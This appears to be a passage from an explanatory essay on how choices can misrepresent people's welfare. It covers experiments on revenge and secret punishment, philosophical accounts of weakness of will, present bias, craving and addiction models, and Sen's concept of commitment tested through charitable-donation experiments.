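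Andreas Eder and colleagues looked for a brief pleasure that people might miss when asked about their mood. In *Sweet Revenge Feels Less Bitter* (2021), participants played a game against two fictitious opponents, one of whom repeatedly provoked them with blasts of noise. Participants believed they always chose whom to blast. Warren (2021), in *Revenge is sweet*, explains that the computer secretly chose for them in some trials because vengeful people would otherwise select their own targets. Participants then rated an unfamiliar Chinese character as pleasant or unpleasant, on the theory that a person's current mood affects the rating.

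Participants who tended to seek revenge rated the characters as more pleasant after punishing the provoker than after punishing the other opponent. In a second experiment, they gave the highest ratings when nobody was punished. Revenge apparently felt better than hurting an innocent person but worse than hurting no one, which is consistent with Carlsmith's result. However, researchers disagree about what this rating task measures, and a blast of noise in a game is very different from most real grievances.

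Reluctance to admit enjoying revenge is a poor explanation for the gap in Carlsmith's experiment, because the forecasters had as much reason to hide their pleasure as the punishers did. The evidence that people have reason to hide it is also mixed. *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?* (Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer, 2024) found that 986 Polish students judged a betrayed lover who took revenge more harshly if she enjoyed it. But in a second study, participants who imagined enjoying their own revenge did not expect others to think them less moral.

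People can take revenge to feel better even if it doesn't improve their mood. Carlsmith and colleagues describe an experiment by Brad Bushman and colleagues in which angry participants who believed that venting relieves anger were more aggressive than those who didn't. The difference disappeared when participants thought they had taken a pill that froze their mood, so at least some of the aggression was an attempt to feel better.

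### Punishing in secret

If people punish only to deter cheats or to send them a message, they should not punish a cheat who will never find out about it. Crockett and colleagues tested this with 111 men, who each made decisions in 54 one-off games. In each game, the man and a bystander entrusted money to a third player, who returned none, a quarter or half of it. The man could then spend up to 5 Swiss francs on punishment, and each franc he spent cost the third player two.

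In "open" games, the third player would receive a letter saying whether the man had punished him and by how much. In "hidden" games he would learn nothing, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much he had started with. The men had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this. The researchers paid each of them according to one randomly chosen game.

The men still paid to punish in secret, and they did so more when the third player had returned nothing than when he had been fair. Neither deterrence nor the wish to send a message can explain this. In other games, a computer decided how much the third player returned. Someone who was spiteful or disliked having less money than others should have punished just as much in these games, but the men punished more when the third player had made the selfish choice himself.

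A natural interpretation is that the men wanted him to get what he deserved. But a punisher knows about his own secret punishment, so they could also have been paying for the pleasure of getting even. Or they may have been following a habit from ordinary life, where people usually notice when someone punishes them. Passing a quiz on the rules might not break that habit.

The men punished more often and spent more in open games, so many of them also cared about what the cheat would learn. When Crockett and colleagues asked them about their motives, those who said they wanted to deter cheats tended to spend more in open games than in hidden ones, with a correlation of 0.42. But their stated desire for retribution had almost no correlation (0.02) with how much they spent on punishment in hidden games. People may not recognise a desire for retribution in themselves, or may not want to admit to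 it, so asking them why they punished might not reveal their motive.

Someone who cares about people getting what they deserve should also object when a cheat harms a stranger. In some of the games, the third player decided only how much to return to the bystander, and the men still punished selfish choices in secret, though less than when they were the victims. *Do humans really punish altruistically* (2013), by Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough, reports conflicting evidence from an experiment designed to avoid flaws in earlier studies. In that experiment, victims punished but witnesses did not, and the witnesses mostly felt envy at the cheat's gains rather than moral anger.

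Witnesses do punish when it is free. Blain, Marks and colleagues (2022), in *Observing others give & take*, had 67 people watch what they thought were strangers dividing money. The worse they felt about a division, the more they fined the person responsible, but selfishness affected their fines more strongly than their feelings. How upset people say they are may therefore not fully predict how much they will punish.

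### Telling the cheat why

The men may have punished more in the open games to deter the cheat, to make him feel bad, or to have him understand. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, separated these motives by making people give up some of the punishment to send a message.

The researchers paired participants online and paid both members of each pair $1.50 for a tedious task of adjusting 50 sliders on a screen. One member assigned the other, the victim, at least 40 of the 50. The victims didn't know that the researchers had allowed only unfair splits. Each victim then learned that both members would get a surprise $1 bonus and that the victim could cut the other person's bonus by 50 or 90 cents at no cost. The 90-cent cut never came with a message, while the 50-cent cut came with a message that varied between groups. The table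 shows the percentage of the 805 victims who chose each option.

| Message with the 50-cent cut | No cut | 50-cent cut | 90-cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 20 | 43 |
| Your bonus has been cut | 31 | 26 | 42 |
| It has been cut because you were unfair | 34 | 41 | 25 |
| Your partner cut it because you were unfair | 32 | 34 | 34 |

Many more people chose the milder punishment when the offender would be told the reason for it, and most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have chosen the harsher one. They let him keep 40 cents more so that he would learn why he had lost the rest. Telling him about the cut without the reason had a small effect that could be due to chance, as did revealing who had made it.

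Molnar and colleagues found that victims expected the offender to feel about equally bad with or without the reason, so it seems unlikely that they gave it to hurt him more. Deterrence had some influence, since victims who thought the milder punishment would improve his behaviour chose it more often. Adjusting for these expectations reduced the effect of giving a reason from 15 percentage points to 12. The researchers conclude that most victims who wanted to explain themselves weren't trying to teach a lesson. But one rating on a scale is a crude measure of what someone hopes to achieve, so deterrence may explain more of the effect than this adjustment captured.

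Molnar and colleagues also report very little evidence of "pure retributive preferences". This appears to contradict Crockett's result, partly because Crockett and colleagues use "retribution" for wanting a wrongdoer to lose money, while Molnar and colleagues use it for wanting him to suffer. Even with no message available, 63 percent of victims in Molnar's experiment cut the offender's bonus, though the offender didn't know it had been larger. Molnar and colleagues attribute this to a desire for a fair distribution of money. Their experiment had no version in which a computer assigned the work, so it can't distinguish that desire from wanting the offender to get what he deserved.

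### What the avenger might be buying

The possible motives can be written as terms in a utility function:

U = money kept + a × own mood + b × offender's loss + c × offender's understanding

Here a, b and c are the amounts of money she would give up for one unit of each. "Own mood" must mean the mood she expects when she chooses. The offender's loss counts separately only if she wants it for its own sake, not because it will please her. Someone who wants deterrence may care about the offender's understanding only as a way to protect his next victim.

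The avenger pays £10 if the last three terms together are worth more than £10 to her. Any one of them could be enough, so her choice doesn't reveal which she cares about. To find out, an observer would need to see her make more choices in which one term changes and the others stay as steady as possible.

| What she may want | A choice that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| Money | Raise the price of the same punishment and see when she stops paying. |
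| A better mood | Convince her that her mood can't change for the next few hours. If she wants only to feel better, she should keep her money. |
| The offender's loss | Let her punish in secret, once when he cheated and once when a computer made the same decision for him. If she wants him to get what he deserves, she should pay only when he cheated. |
| The offender's understanding | Offer her a smaller fine with an explanation or a larger one without. Repeat the offer when he will never be able to cheat again, which removes deterrence as a reason to explain. |

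An observer could estimate a, b and c from enough such choices, provided that the weights stay the same across situations and the observer knows what she expects. Suppose two avengers each pay £10, one because she thinks revenge will cheer her up, and the other because she wants the cheat to lose, whatever it does to her mood. If both came to believe Carlsmith's results, the first should keep her money next time. The second would pay again, now expecting to feel worse, and would be knowingly giving up happiness for revenge, as Hume thought people do.

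## Acting on urges

The avenger can say what she got for her £10, but a smoker who resolved on Sunday to stop and lit a cigarette on Tuesday may not be able to say what he got from it. He may believe, even as he smokes, that it would be better not to. Philosophers call it weakness of will, or akrasia, when someone freely and intentionally does one thing while judging that another would be better, all things considered.

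People are weak-willed only if they act against their overall judgement of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes a man who eats chocolate mousse although he thinks dry cereal would be healthier. He isn't weak-willed if he thinks the mousse is the better dessert on the whole. The promise-keeper isn't weak-willed either, because she gives up a happier day to do what she thinks best.

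### Davidson's puzzle

Socrates thought weakness of will was impossible, and the moral philosopher R. M. Hare defended a similar view in 1952. According to Hare, judging that one ought to do something entails commanding oneself to do it, and anyone who sincerely accepts such a command obeys it if he can. On this view, a smoker's choice to smoke reveals what he really thinks he ought to do, much as economists take choices to reveal preferences. If the smoker says he thought he ought to stop, Hare can reply that the smoker could not resist the craving, or that he only meant other people would say he ought to stop.

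Some smokers may fit one of those descriptions, but J. L. Austin gave an example that fits neither. An ice-cream dessert is divided into one portion for each person at the table, and a diner takes two. He doesn't lose control or snatch at the dish. Austin wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

Donald Davidson, in a 1970 paper, traced the puzzle to two principles that both seem true:

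1. If a person wants to do A more than B and believes he is free to do either, he will do A if he does either one intentionally.
2. If he judges that A is better than B, he wants to do A more than B.

Together they imply that nobody who judges abstaining better will intentionally smoke. Davidson kept both principles but distinguished the conditional judgement "Given everything I have considered, abstaining is better", which is about where the reasons point, from the unconditional judgement "Abstaining is better". A detective can think that all his evidence points to the colonel without yet concluding that the colonel did it. Similarly, the weak-willed smoker makes the conditional judgement but never draws the unconditional conclusion, so he neither breaks the two principles nor contradicts himself. He is still irrational, because he violates a further rule, that people should act on their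 judgement of all the available reasons. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum points out that Davidson also holds that such a person accepts the unconditional judgement that the worse option is better.

Many philosophers find that hard to believe. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam says without qualification that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he keeps drinking. If Sam is possible, one of the principles is false. Alfred Mele rejects the second, because how strongly a person wants something can differ from how good he thinks it is, especially when a reward is close. Mele's critics ask whether someone driven by a desire he thinks so little of is still acting freely.

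Richard Holton argued in 1999 that by weakness of will ordinary people mean giving up a resolution too easily, rather than acting against one's own judgement. A smoker who persuades himself on Tuesday that one cigarette won't hurt has broken his resolution without acting against his current judgement. *What in the world is weakness of will?* reports experiments in which neither account matched how people use the phrase. People were readier to apply it when someone broke a resolution and when someone acted against their own judgement, but the morality of the act also affected their answers.

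### What a person values and what moves him

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) distinguished valuing from desiring to explain how people can act against their own judgement. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, even though he sees nothing good in doing so. More often, people see some good in what they desire, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest.

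Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations that produce his judgements about what to do, from his motivational system, the considerations that move him to act. The two must overlap a good deal, since something that never moved a person would hardly count as one of his values. But they can differ, and a utility function fitted to the smoker's acts would describe only his motivational system.

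Watson doubted that behaviour could easily distinguish valuing from desiring, because both dispose people to pursue things. He suggested that a person's values are the aims and principles they would defend, in a calm and honest moment, as part of a good life. Benjamin and colleagues made a rough attempt to find out people's values by asking what they would want themselves to choose.

What people sincerely call worthwhile can be misleading, because a desire can temporarily change their answer. Guilt is also an unreliable sign of what someone values. A person with a strict upbringing may feel guilty at the thought of divorce long after he has stopped seeing any reason against it.

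### The same cigarette on two days

Economists often model the smoker's reversal as present bias, an extra weight on what happens now. In the simplest version, a person multiplies the value of anything that happens later by a factor b below 1. Suppose b is 0.6, a cigarette is worth 5 to the smoker when he smokes it and −7 the next day, and not smoking is worth 0.

| When he decides | Score for smoking on Tuesday | Decision |
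|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0.6 × (5 − 7) = −1.2 | Refuse |
| Tuesday | 5 − 0.6 × 7 = 0.8 | Smoke |

The cigarette hasn't changed, and he has learned nothing new about it. On Sunday the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so b shrinks them equally and he plans to refuse however small b is. On Tuesday the pleasure is immediate, so b shrinks only the harm, and he smokes if b is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

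The same calculation makes "one last cigarette" attractive. Smoking today and then stopping scores 0.8, which is higher than the score for stopping now. If he faces the choice again tomorrow, he will reach the same conclusion, and he will lose 2 every day.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains such reversals with a curve of value that rises steeply as a reward gets close. He thinks people can resist an urge by treating today's choice as a prediction of later ones. Suppose the smoker believes that if he smokes today he will smoke tomorrow too, and that if he refuses today he will refuse tomorrow. Smoking today then scores 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so he refuses, although b is still 0.6.

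### Which ranking is his own?

Algorithms can try to infer b from behaviour, but knowing b does not settle whether Sunday's ranking or Tuesday's is really the smoker's. There is a good case for Sunday's, because it gives the two days equal weight and he probably returns to it on Wednesday. Someone who spends longer on social media than she meant to might defend her earlier plan in the same way.

But a plan can be wrong. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly imagines Emily, who believes she should finish her doctorate in chemistry and dismisses her growing restlessness and sadness. One day she quits on impulse, against her own judgement. Her talents don't suit chemistry, so she has most reason to quit. Arpaly concludes that a person's best judgement is "just another belief", with no special authority. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily still reasoned badly because she ignored her own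 conclusion.

Both can be right, because they are assessing different things. An observer who wants to know what would be good for Emily should care more about what her judgement left out than about whether she followed it. The smoker's judgement on Sunday may also have left something out, because the value of 5 is his forecast, made while calm, of what a cigarette will be worth to him when he craves one.

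### Wanting without liking

Someone who craves a cigarette may not expect to enjoy it. Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that separate brain processes produce wanting and liking. They use "wanting" to mean a pull towards a reward. This pull need not be conscious, and cues such as the sight of a lighter can trigger it. They think dopamine drives wanting but not pleasure. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to drug cues for months or years, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or falls.

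The idea came from experiments on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. The rats never voluntarily ate or drank again, but they still licked their lips when sugar solution reached their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

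In a more extreme experiment, researchers activated the same circuits by stimulating part of the amygdala whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and even climbed over a barrier to reach it.

A rat's facial expressions are indirect evidence of pleasure, but people can rate what they feel. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, give normal ratings to milkshakes. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

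In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt no effect from either and said both were worthless, and they often insisted that they had pressed the two buttons equally. But they had pressed the cocaine button more, revealing a consistent preference that they did not know they had.

A psychological hedonist might say that addicts take drugs to escape the misery of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but point out that people also relapse without distress, long after withdrawal has ended. Other critics argue that addicts simply choose drugs, since they respond to incentives and many stop by their thirties or forties. Robinson and Berridge accept that addicts can often resist, but they think a craving distorts choice rather than bypassing it, and that someone who resists many times may still relapse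 after one failure.

For ordinary choices, the most important objection is that wanting and liking may seldom separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding something is, and that the exceptions often involve drugs, disease or direct interference with dopamine. That would fit the surveys by Benjamin and colleagues, in which choices and predicted happiness closely agreed. Choosing apples over oranges is probably good evidence of what someone enjoys, though an addict's drug purchases may not be.

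### What craving does to a price

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study by Gary Badger, George Loewenstein and colleagues of how craving changes what people will give up for a drug. The 13 participants were being treated for heroin addiction with regular doses of a substitute, buprenorphine. They made real choices between cash and an extra dose in five days' time, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $35 when asked just after a dose, and $60 when asked just before one, when they were craving.

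Both prices were for the same dose on the same future day, when the patients would be craving regardless of how they felt when asked. Present bias alone cannot explain the gap, because the extra dose was equally far away in both cases. The satisfied patients apparently failed to imagine how much they would want it. When craving patients could have the extra dose immediately, they valued it at $75. The sample is tiny, but if these figures are typical, a person planning in a calm state may value the drug at less than half of what they will when the time comes.

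Craving can also reorder ordinary preferences within minutes. In *The computational form of craving is a selective multiplication of economic value*, Konova, Louie and Glimcher (2018) had 44 people fast for four hours and then bid real money for 15 snacks. Each person then spent three minutes with one tempting snack, such as a Snickers bar, while recalling a time they had eaten it. Their bids for it rose by 66 cents, or 38 percent, and its median rank rose from eighth to fourth. Bids for the most similar snack rose by 26 cents, but bids for the least similar hardly changed, so the participants had not just become hungrier. The effect faded slowly, and bids would have taken about two hours to return to normal.

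In a second experiment, people bid for different quantities of a snack, and craving seemed to multiply the snack's value instead of adding a fixed amount. Craving could therefore also explain why the smoker smoked on Tuesday. Suppose he has no present bias, so b is 1, but craving multiplies the cigarette's value by 1.5. Smoking then scores 7.5 − 7 = 0.5, so he smokes. An observer who saw only Sunday's plan and Tuesday's cigarette could not tell which explanation was right. Offering him an immediate cigarette when he wasn't craving one would help distinguish them, since present bias predicts that he would still take it.

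### Keeping one utility function

Some economists have tried to explain addiction without assuming that a person's ranking of options reverses. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction (1988), the enjoyment of smoking depends on how much someone has smoked before. Suppose on a given day a non-smoker would get a utility of 5 from smoking and 3 from abstaining, while a habitual smoker would get 2 from smoking and −4 from abstaining. The habit makes him worse off whether or not he smokes that day, but it raises the gain from smoking from 2 to 6. Becker and Murphy assume that people foresee these effects and follow the plan that is best over their whole lives.

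If Becker and Murphy are right, smokers should cut down when they expect prices to rise, because their habit is about to become more expensive. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman (1994) found this pattern in American cigarette sales. But Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst (2004) showed that the usual statistical test can also make milk, eggs and oranges look rationally addictive. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi (2001) studied tax rises that had become law but not yet taken effect, and found stronger evidence that smokers look ahead. They also showed that smokers with present bias would look ahead too, so this behaviour does not favour Becker and Murphy's theory over its rival.

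The theories differ on commitment devices, which are ways of restricting one's own later choices. A rational addict who follows his plans has no reason to sacrifice anything for one, but a person with present bias does if he foresees that he will give in. On Sunday, the smoker would give up as much as 1.2 to make Tuesday's cigarette unavailable.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) offered another reason to pay, which is that resisting temptation is itself unpleasant. Their theory ranks menus, the sets of options a person might face later. Each option has a value u, apart from temptation, and a degree of temptation v. The person picks the option with the highest u + v, and the menu as a whole is worth:

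highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

Let abstaining have u = 0 and v = 0, and smoking u = −2 and v = 1. A menu with only abstaining is worth 0. If smoking is added, he still abstains, because u + v is 0 for abstaining and −1 for smoking, but the menu is now worth 0 − 1 = −1. He would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to remove cigarettes that he would never have smoked. If v for smoking were 3 instead, he would smoke, and the menu would be worth 1 − 3 = −2.

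| Theory | Why he smokes on Tuesday | Would he pay on Sunday to remove the cigarettes? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | His habit makes it worthwhile overall | No |
| Present bias | The pleasure is now and the cost is later | Yes, if he expects to give in |
| Temptation costs | Resisting would cost him too much | Yes, even if he expects to resist |

Some smokers will risk money to help themselves quit. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Eleven percent signed up, which the theory of rational addiction can't easily explain, and the offer raised the share who passed the test by about 3 percentage points. The choice of the 89 percent who declined is harder to interpret, because they may have been content to smoke or wrongly confident that they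 could quit unaided.

If resisting temptation is itself unpleasant, people may want to remove even temptations they expect to resist. Present bias alone gives them no reason to do so. Séverine Toussaert (2018) tested this with participants who did a tedious task and could be tempted to read a story instead. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have the story available, although they expected to resist it. Nearly all of those who then faced the temptation did resist.

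Gul and Pesendorfer's theory therefore keeps one consistent ordering, at least for people like these, but it is an ordering of menus. The theory predicts what a person picks from a menu by adding u and v. If v is something like Berridge's "wanting", the smoker might endorse only u, and an AI that learned to maximise u + v for him would give him cigarettes.

### Does the brain use one scale?

All these theories give each option a number, and neuroscientists disagree about whether brains do too. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in 2012 that they do, and that a region behind the forehead, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, represents the value of very different rewards on a common scale. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defends the general idea by arguing that people can trade off things as different as food, money and safety.

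Brain scans provide some support for a common scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which is sceptical of such a scale, describes evidence that the same brain regions respond to money, smells, tastes and attractive faces, and that one of these regions tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at such faces. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) scanned people as they chose between a safe option and a lottery they either saw or heard described. A program trained on brain activity from the visual choices could identify the value of the spoken ones.

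Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv replied in 2021 that the brain may not normally compute such values. It could learn directly which action to take in each situation, or follow simple rules, and activity that rises with value in an experiment may have some other function. Interfering with the brain has not resolved the dispute. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that inactivating a region researchers often credit with computing value left economic choices unaffected. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), however, concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to comparing values. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, lesions there have had conflicting effects, and several other regions carry value signals.

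The answer would matter less for the smoker than it might seem. *Representations of Value in the Brain* calls a common scale mathematically necessary for consistent choices, but consistency requires only that an observer could assign numbers that fit the choices. Someone who always picks whatever comes highest on a memorised list chooses consistently without computing any values. Conversely, Konova's participants may have valued every snack on a single scale both before and after three minutes with a chocolate bar, yet their rankings changed.

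## Acting from duty

Unlike the smoker, who may be unable to say what he got from Tuesday's cigarette, the promise-keeper knows exactly why she is carrying boxes up a staircase when she could be at the seaside: she said she would. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen argued that the standard economic picture of a person excludes reasons like hers.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two ways other people's troubles can influence what someone does, which he called sympathy and commitment. If knowing that a government tortures prisoners makes a woman feel sick, that is sympathy, because the prisoners' suffering lowers her own welfare. If the knowledge leaves her no worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. By "welfare" Sen meant roughly a person's own sense of how well off she is, which is close to happiness.

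Economists can deal with sympathy easily. Suppose the promise-keeper would get 6 units of welfare from the seaside and 2 from lifting furniture. If her friend's relief would add 5, helping brings her 7 in all, so she is better off keeping her word. If it would add only 1, helping brings her 3, and she loses 3 units by keeping her word. An observer sees her carrying boxes either way. If he takes her choice as evidence of what is best for her, he will be right in the first case, where she acts from sympathy, but wrong in the second, where she acts from commitment. This is why Sen thought commitment, unlike sympathy, breaks the link between choice and welfare.

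Some of the medical students seem to have acted from commitment, because they gave their partners' wishes more weight when ranking residencies than when predicting their own happiness. Sympathy can't easily explain the difference, since their predictions should already have included any pleasure they expected to get from their partners' happiness.

A committed person doesn't have to lose by her choice, though. If it rains at the seaside, the promise-keeper may have a better day helping her friend indoors, but she would have helped in any weather. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, argues that commitment differs from sympathy in the reason for the choice, not in its effect on the chooser's welfare. He adds that people who act from sympathy need not be aiming at their own welfare. A mother may feel better after helping her son without having helped him for that purpose.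 To tell commitment from sympathy, an observer therefore has to know what the person would have done if duty and welfare had favored different choices.

### One ranking for everything

Sen objected more broadly that economists gave each person a single preference ordering and expected it to represent her interests, her view of what she should do, and her actual behaviour. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Someone who saw no difference between the three might be, in Sen's words, "a bit of a fool", even if her choices were perfectly consistent.

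The promise-keeper needs at least three rankings of her options:

| Ranking | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her interests, ignoring sympathy | Seaside | Stay at home | Help |
| Her welfare, including sympathy | Seaside | Help | Stay at home |
| Her choices | Help | Seaside | Stay at home |

All three rankings are complete and transitive, so a utility function can represent each of them. A problem arises when someone estimates the ranking of her choices and then treats it as the ranking of her welfare.

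Sen proposed that people also have rankings of rankings. A moral view can order all the ways of ranking one's options, not just pick out the best one. Someone who takes promises seriously might put the ranking that matches the promise-keeper's choices first, her ranking by welfare second, and her ranking by narrow interests last. The order of the lower two still matters. If her seaside trip fell through and she had stopped caring about her promise, she would still help her friend out of sympathy if she followed her welfare ranking, but she would stay at home if she followed her narrow interests.

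Rankings of rankings can also express what a person wishes she preferred. Sen's examples are people who wish they liked vegetarian food more or enjoyed smoking less. The smoker acts on a ranking that puts smoking above abstaining, but he would rather have a ranking that puts abstaining first.

Choices can reveal something about these higher rankings. A smoker who stakes his savings on quitting is trying to make himself act on a different ranking. But Sen's proposal doesn't explain why the higher ranking should have more authority. Gary Watson raised this difficulty for Harry Frankfurt's similar theory, in which people have desires about their own desires. A desire about a desire is still a desire, and a person can be as confused or half-hearted about it as about any other.

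### Hausman's and Pettit's replies

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, divide Sen's critique into three steps: people often act from commitment, the usual theory of rational choice can't accommodate this, and so we need a different theory. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Philip Pettit accept that commitment is common and that economists have neglected it, but they think the existing theory can accommodate it.

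Hausman defines preference broadly, as a ranking of options that takes into account everything the person cares about. Duty can shape this ranking, as can pleasure and sympathy. On this definition, the promise-keeper prefers helping over going to the seaside, and she acts on a single ordering.

Pettit disagrees with a stronger claim that Sen made from 1985 onwards. In *Rational Fools*, Sen had argued that people pursue goals other than their own welfare. He later argued that people sometimes don't act on their own goals at all. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he holds that a person can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of her goals, even when those goals include other people's good.

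Sen illustrates the claim in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) with a passenger who is enjoying the sun through an aeroplane window. The man beside her asks her to lower the shade so that he can see the computer game he wants to play. She thinks the game is silly and that he would do better to stop playing, but she lowers the shade. According to Sen, she lets him pursue his goal without adopting it as her own.

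Pettit thinks this misdescribes her. People act to bring about something they want, in light of what they believe, so if she lowers the shade on purpose, she must have some goal in doing so. He distinguishes "phenomenal" desires, roughly those a person feels, from "non-phenomenal" ones, which can move someone without being felt. She may have the goal of being accommodating without feeling any desire to help the man play his game.

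In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd describes a dilemma about commitments that displace a person's goals. If such a commitment comes from outside her own motives, her action hardly counts as her own. If it comes from within, it hasn't displaced her goals. Cudd tries to resolve this by broadening the theory of agency. Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen by arguing that a person can act on a goal that belongs to a group, such as an orchestra or a family, and not to her alone.

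Sen and Hausman disagree mostly about the word "preference". They agree on what the promise-keeper will do, and they agree that she expects to be less happy and that her choice is poor evidence of her welfare. They could fit the same utility function to her behaviour. Both reject the substantive mistake of defining preference broadly enough to include duty and then treating satisfied preferences as a measure of how well off someone is.

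The dispute with Pettit is partly about behaviour. If the passenger has adopted her neighbour's goal, she should be willing to advance it in other ways, perhaps by lending him a charger when his battery runs low. If she is only following a rule about granting small requests, she will lower the shade and do nothing more. Pettit could reply that following the rule is her goal, but if anything a person does on purpose counts as pursuing her own goal, his claim is true by definition, much like the claim that the promise-keeper must have enjoyed helping because she chose it.

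### Decisions that may never take effect

In *Social preferences or sacred values?*, Chen and Schonger (2022) looked for duty by varying the chance that a decision would take effect. In their laboratory experiment, 71 people each wrote down how much of 20 Swiss francs to give to Doctors Without Borders and sealed the paper in an envelope. A public random draw then determined whether the researchers would open the envelope and carry out the decision or shred it unread. Some participants knew their decision had a 15 in 16 chance of being carried out, and others knew theirs had a 3 in 16 chance.

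Someone who cares only about results should write the same number in both cases. Suppose she is deciding whether to give 5 francs more, and she values the charity's gain as much as 2 francs for herself. A lower chance that her decision counts reduces the expected cost and the expected benefit in the same proportion, so if the extra gift isn't worth making at one chance, it isn't worth making at the other. But if she values the decision itself at 2 francs, because she thinks she ought to give more, that benefit is the same at either chance.

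| Value in francs of deciding to give 5 more | 15 in 16 chance | 3 in 16 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to her | 4.69 | 0.94 |
| Expected benefit, if she values the result | 1.88 | 0.38 |
| Benefit, if she values the decision | 2.00 | 2.00 |

She keeps her 5 francs when the decision will probably count, whichever of the two she values. When it probably won't count, she gives them if she values the decision, because the benefit of 2 then exceeds the expected cost.

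In general, let p be the chance that the decision counts, d the donation, and k what the charity receives if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about results maximises

p × u(20 − d, d) + (1 − p) × u(20 − k, k)

where u depends on how much she keeps and how much the charity gets. Her donation d doesn't appear in the second term, so the d that makes the first term largest is the same for every p. If she also cares about the decision, a further term b(d) appears with no p in front of it, and her best donation can change with p.

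Chen and Schonger prove the result from a weaker assumption than expected utility, namely that people don't object to exchanging a worse outcome for a better one with the same probability. The prediction therefore still holds for people who violate some well-known axioms of choice under risk.

The test can't detect people who care only about duty. Someone who first works out what duty requires, and considers money only to break ties, will also choose the same donation at every probability. Only people with mixed motives should change their donations as the probability changes.

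On average, participants gave 25 percent of the money when their decision would probably count and 38 percent when it probably wouldn't. The researchers also varied what happened to the money after shredding:

| If the envelope was shredded | Share donated, 15 in 16 chance | Share donated, 3 in 16 chance |
|---|---|---|
| The participant kept all 20 francs | 28% | 40% |
| The charity received all 20 francs | 20% | 34% |

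This variation tests the rival explanation that people were trying to give the charity a certain amount on average. If shredding left the charity with nothing, such a person would write a larger number to make up for the low chance of it counting. But if shredding gave the charity everything, the charity could already expect more than 16 francs when the chance of counting was 3 in 16, so the same person should write a smaller number. Donations rose in both cases.

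With only 71 participants, the result is fragile. In the main analysis, chance alone would produce a difference this large between 5 and 10 percent of the time. In a larger online experiment with 902 people, donations also rose, from 18 percent when the decision was certain to count to 27 percent when it had a 1 in 100 chance of counting. The statistical evidence was stronger in this experiment, but the probability that the decision would count explained less than 1 percent of the variation in donations.

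Chen and Schonger found that participants spent about as long on decisions that were unlikely to count as on those that were likely to. They therefore saw little sign that people give more in the unlikely cases because they write something generous without thinking.

Self-image is harder to rule out. Nobody else would read a shredded form, but the participant knew what she had written. If she wanted to think of herself as generous, she could do so with only a 3 in 16 chance of having to pay. The pleasure of feeling generous would enter the formula where duty does, as a term in d that doesn't depend on p. Chen and Schonger distinguish the two in principle, because self-image is something a person gets from her decision, but their data can't separate them.

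*Eliciting Moral Preferences* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2022) shows how far concern for one's image can lead people to act as if from duty. The researchers offered nearly 700 people a choice between money for themselves and a €350 donation that would pay for the treatment of five tuberculosis patients in India, enough to save about one life on average. Some chose between the donation and €100. Others saw a list of prices from €0 to €200 and said how much they would give up for the donation, knowing that the researchers would draw one price at random.

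| Percentage who gave up €100 for the donation | Single choice | List of prices |
|---|---|---|
| Image mattered less | 59 | 48 |
| Image mattered more | 63 | 72 |

The list made people look less moral when little was at stake for their image and more moral when a lot was. Someone with no sense of duty may refuse every price on the list, and so appear to treat a life as beyond price, if he cares enough about looking principled. Refusing them all costs him only €100 on average if each price is equally likely. The two methods gave similar answers in a separate experiment with a morally neutral good.

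Each man who punished cheats in secret was paid for only one of his 54 games, so any single punishment was very unlikely to cost him anything. Chen and Schonger warn that this common method exaggerates how much people will pay to act on a duty. If the men felt they ought to punish, they might have spent less on a punishment that was certain to take effect.

### Leaving without being seen

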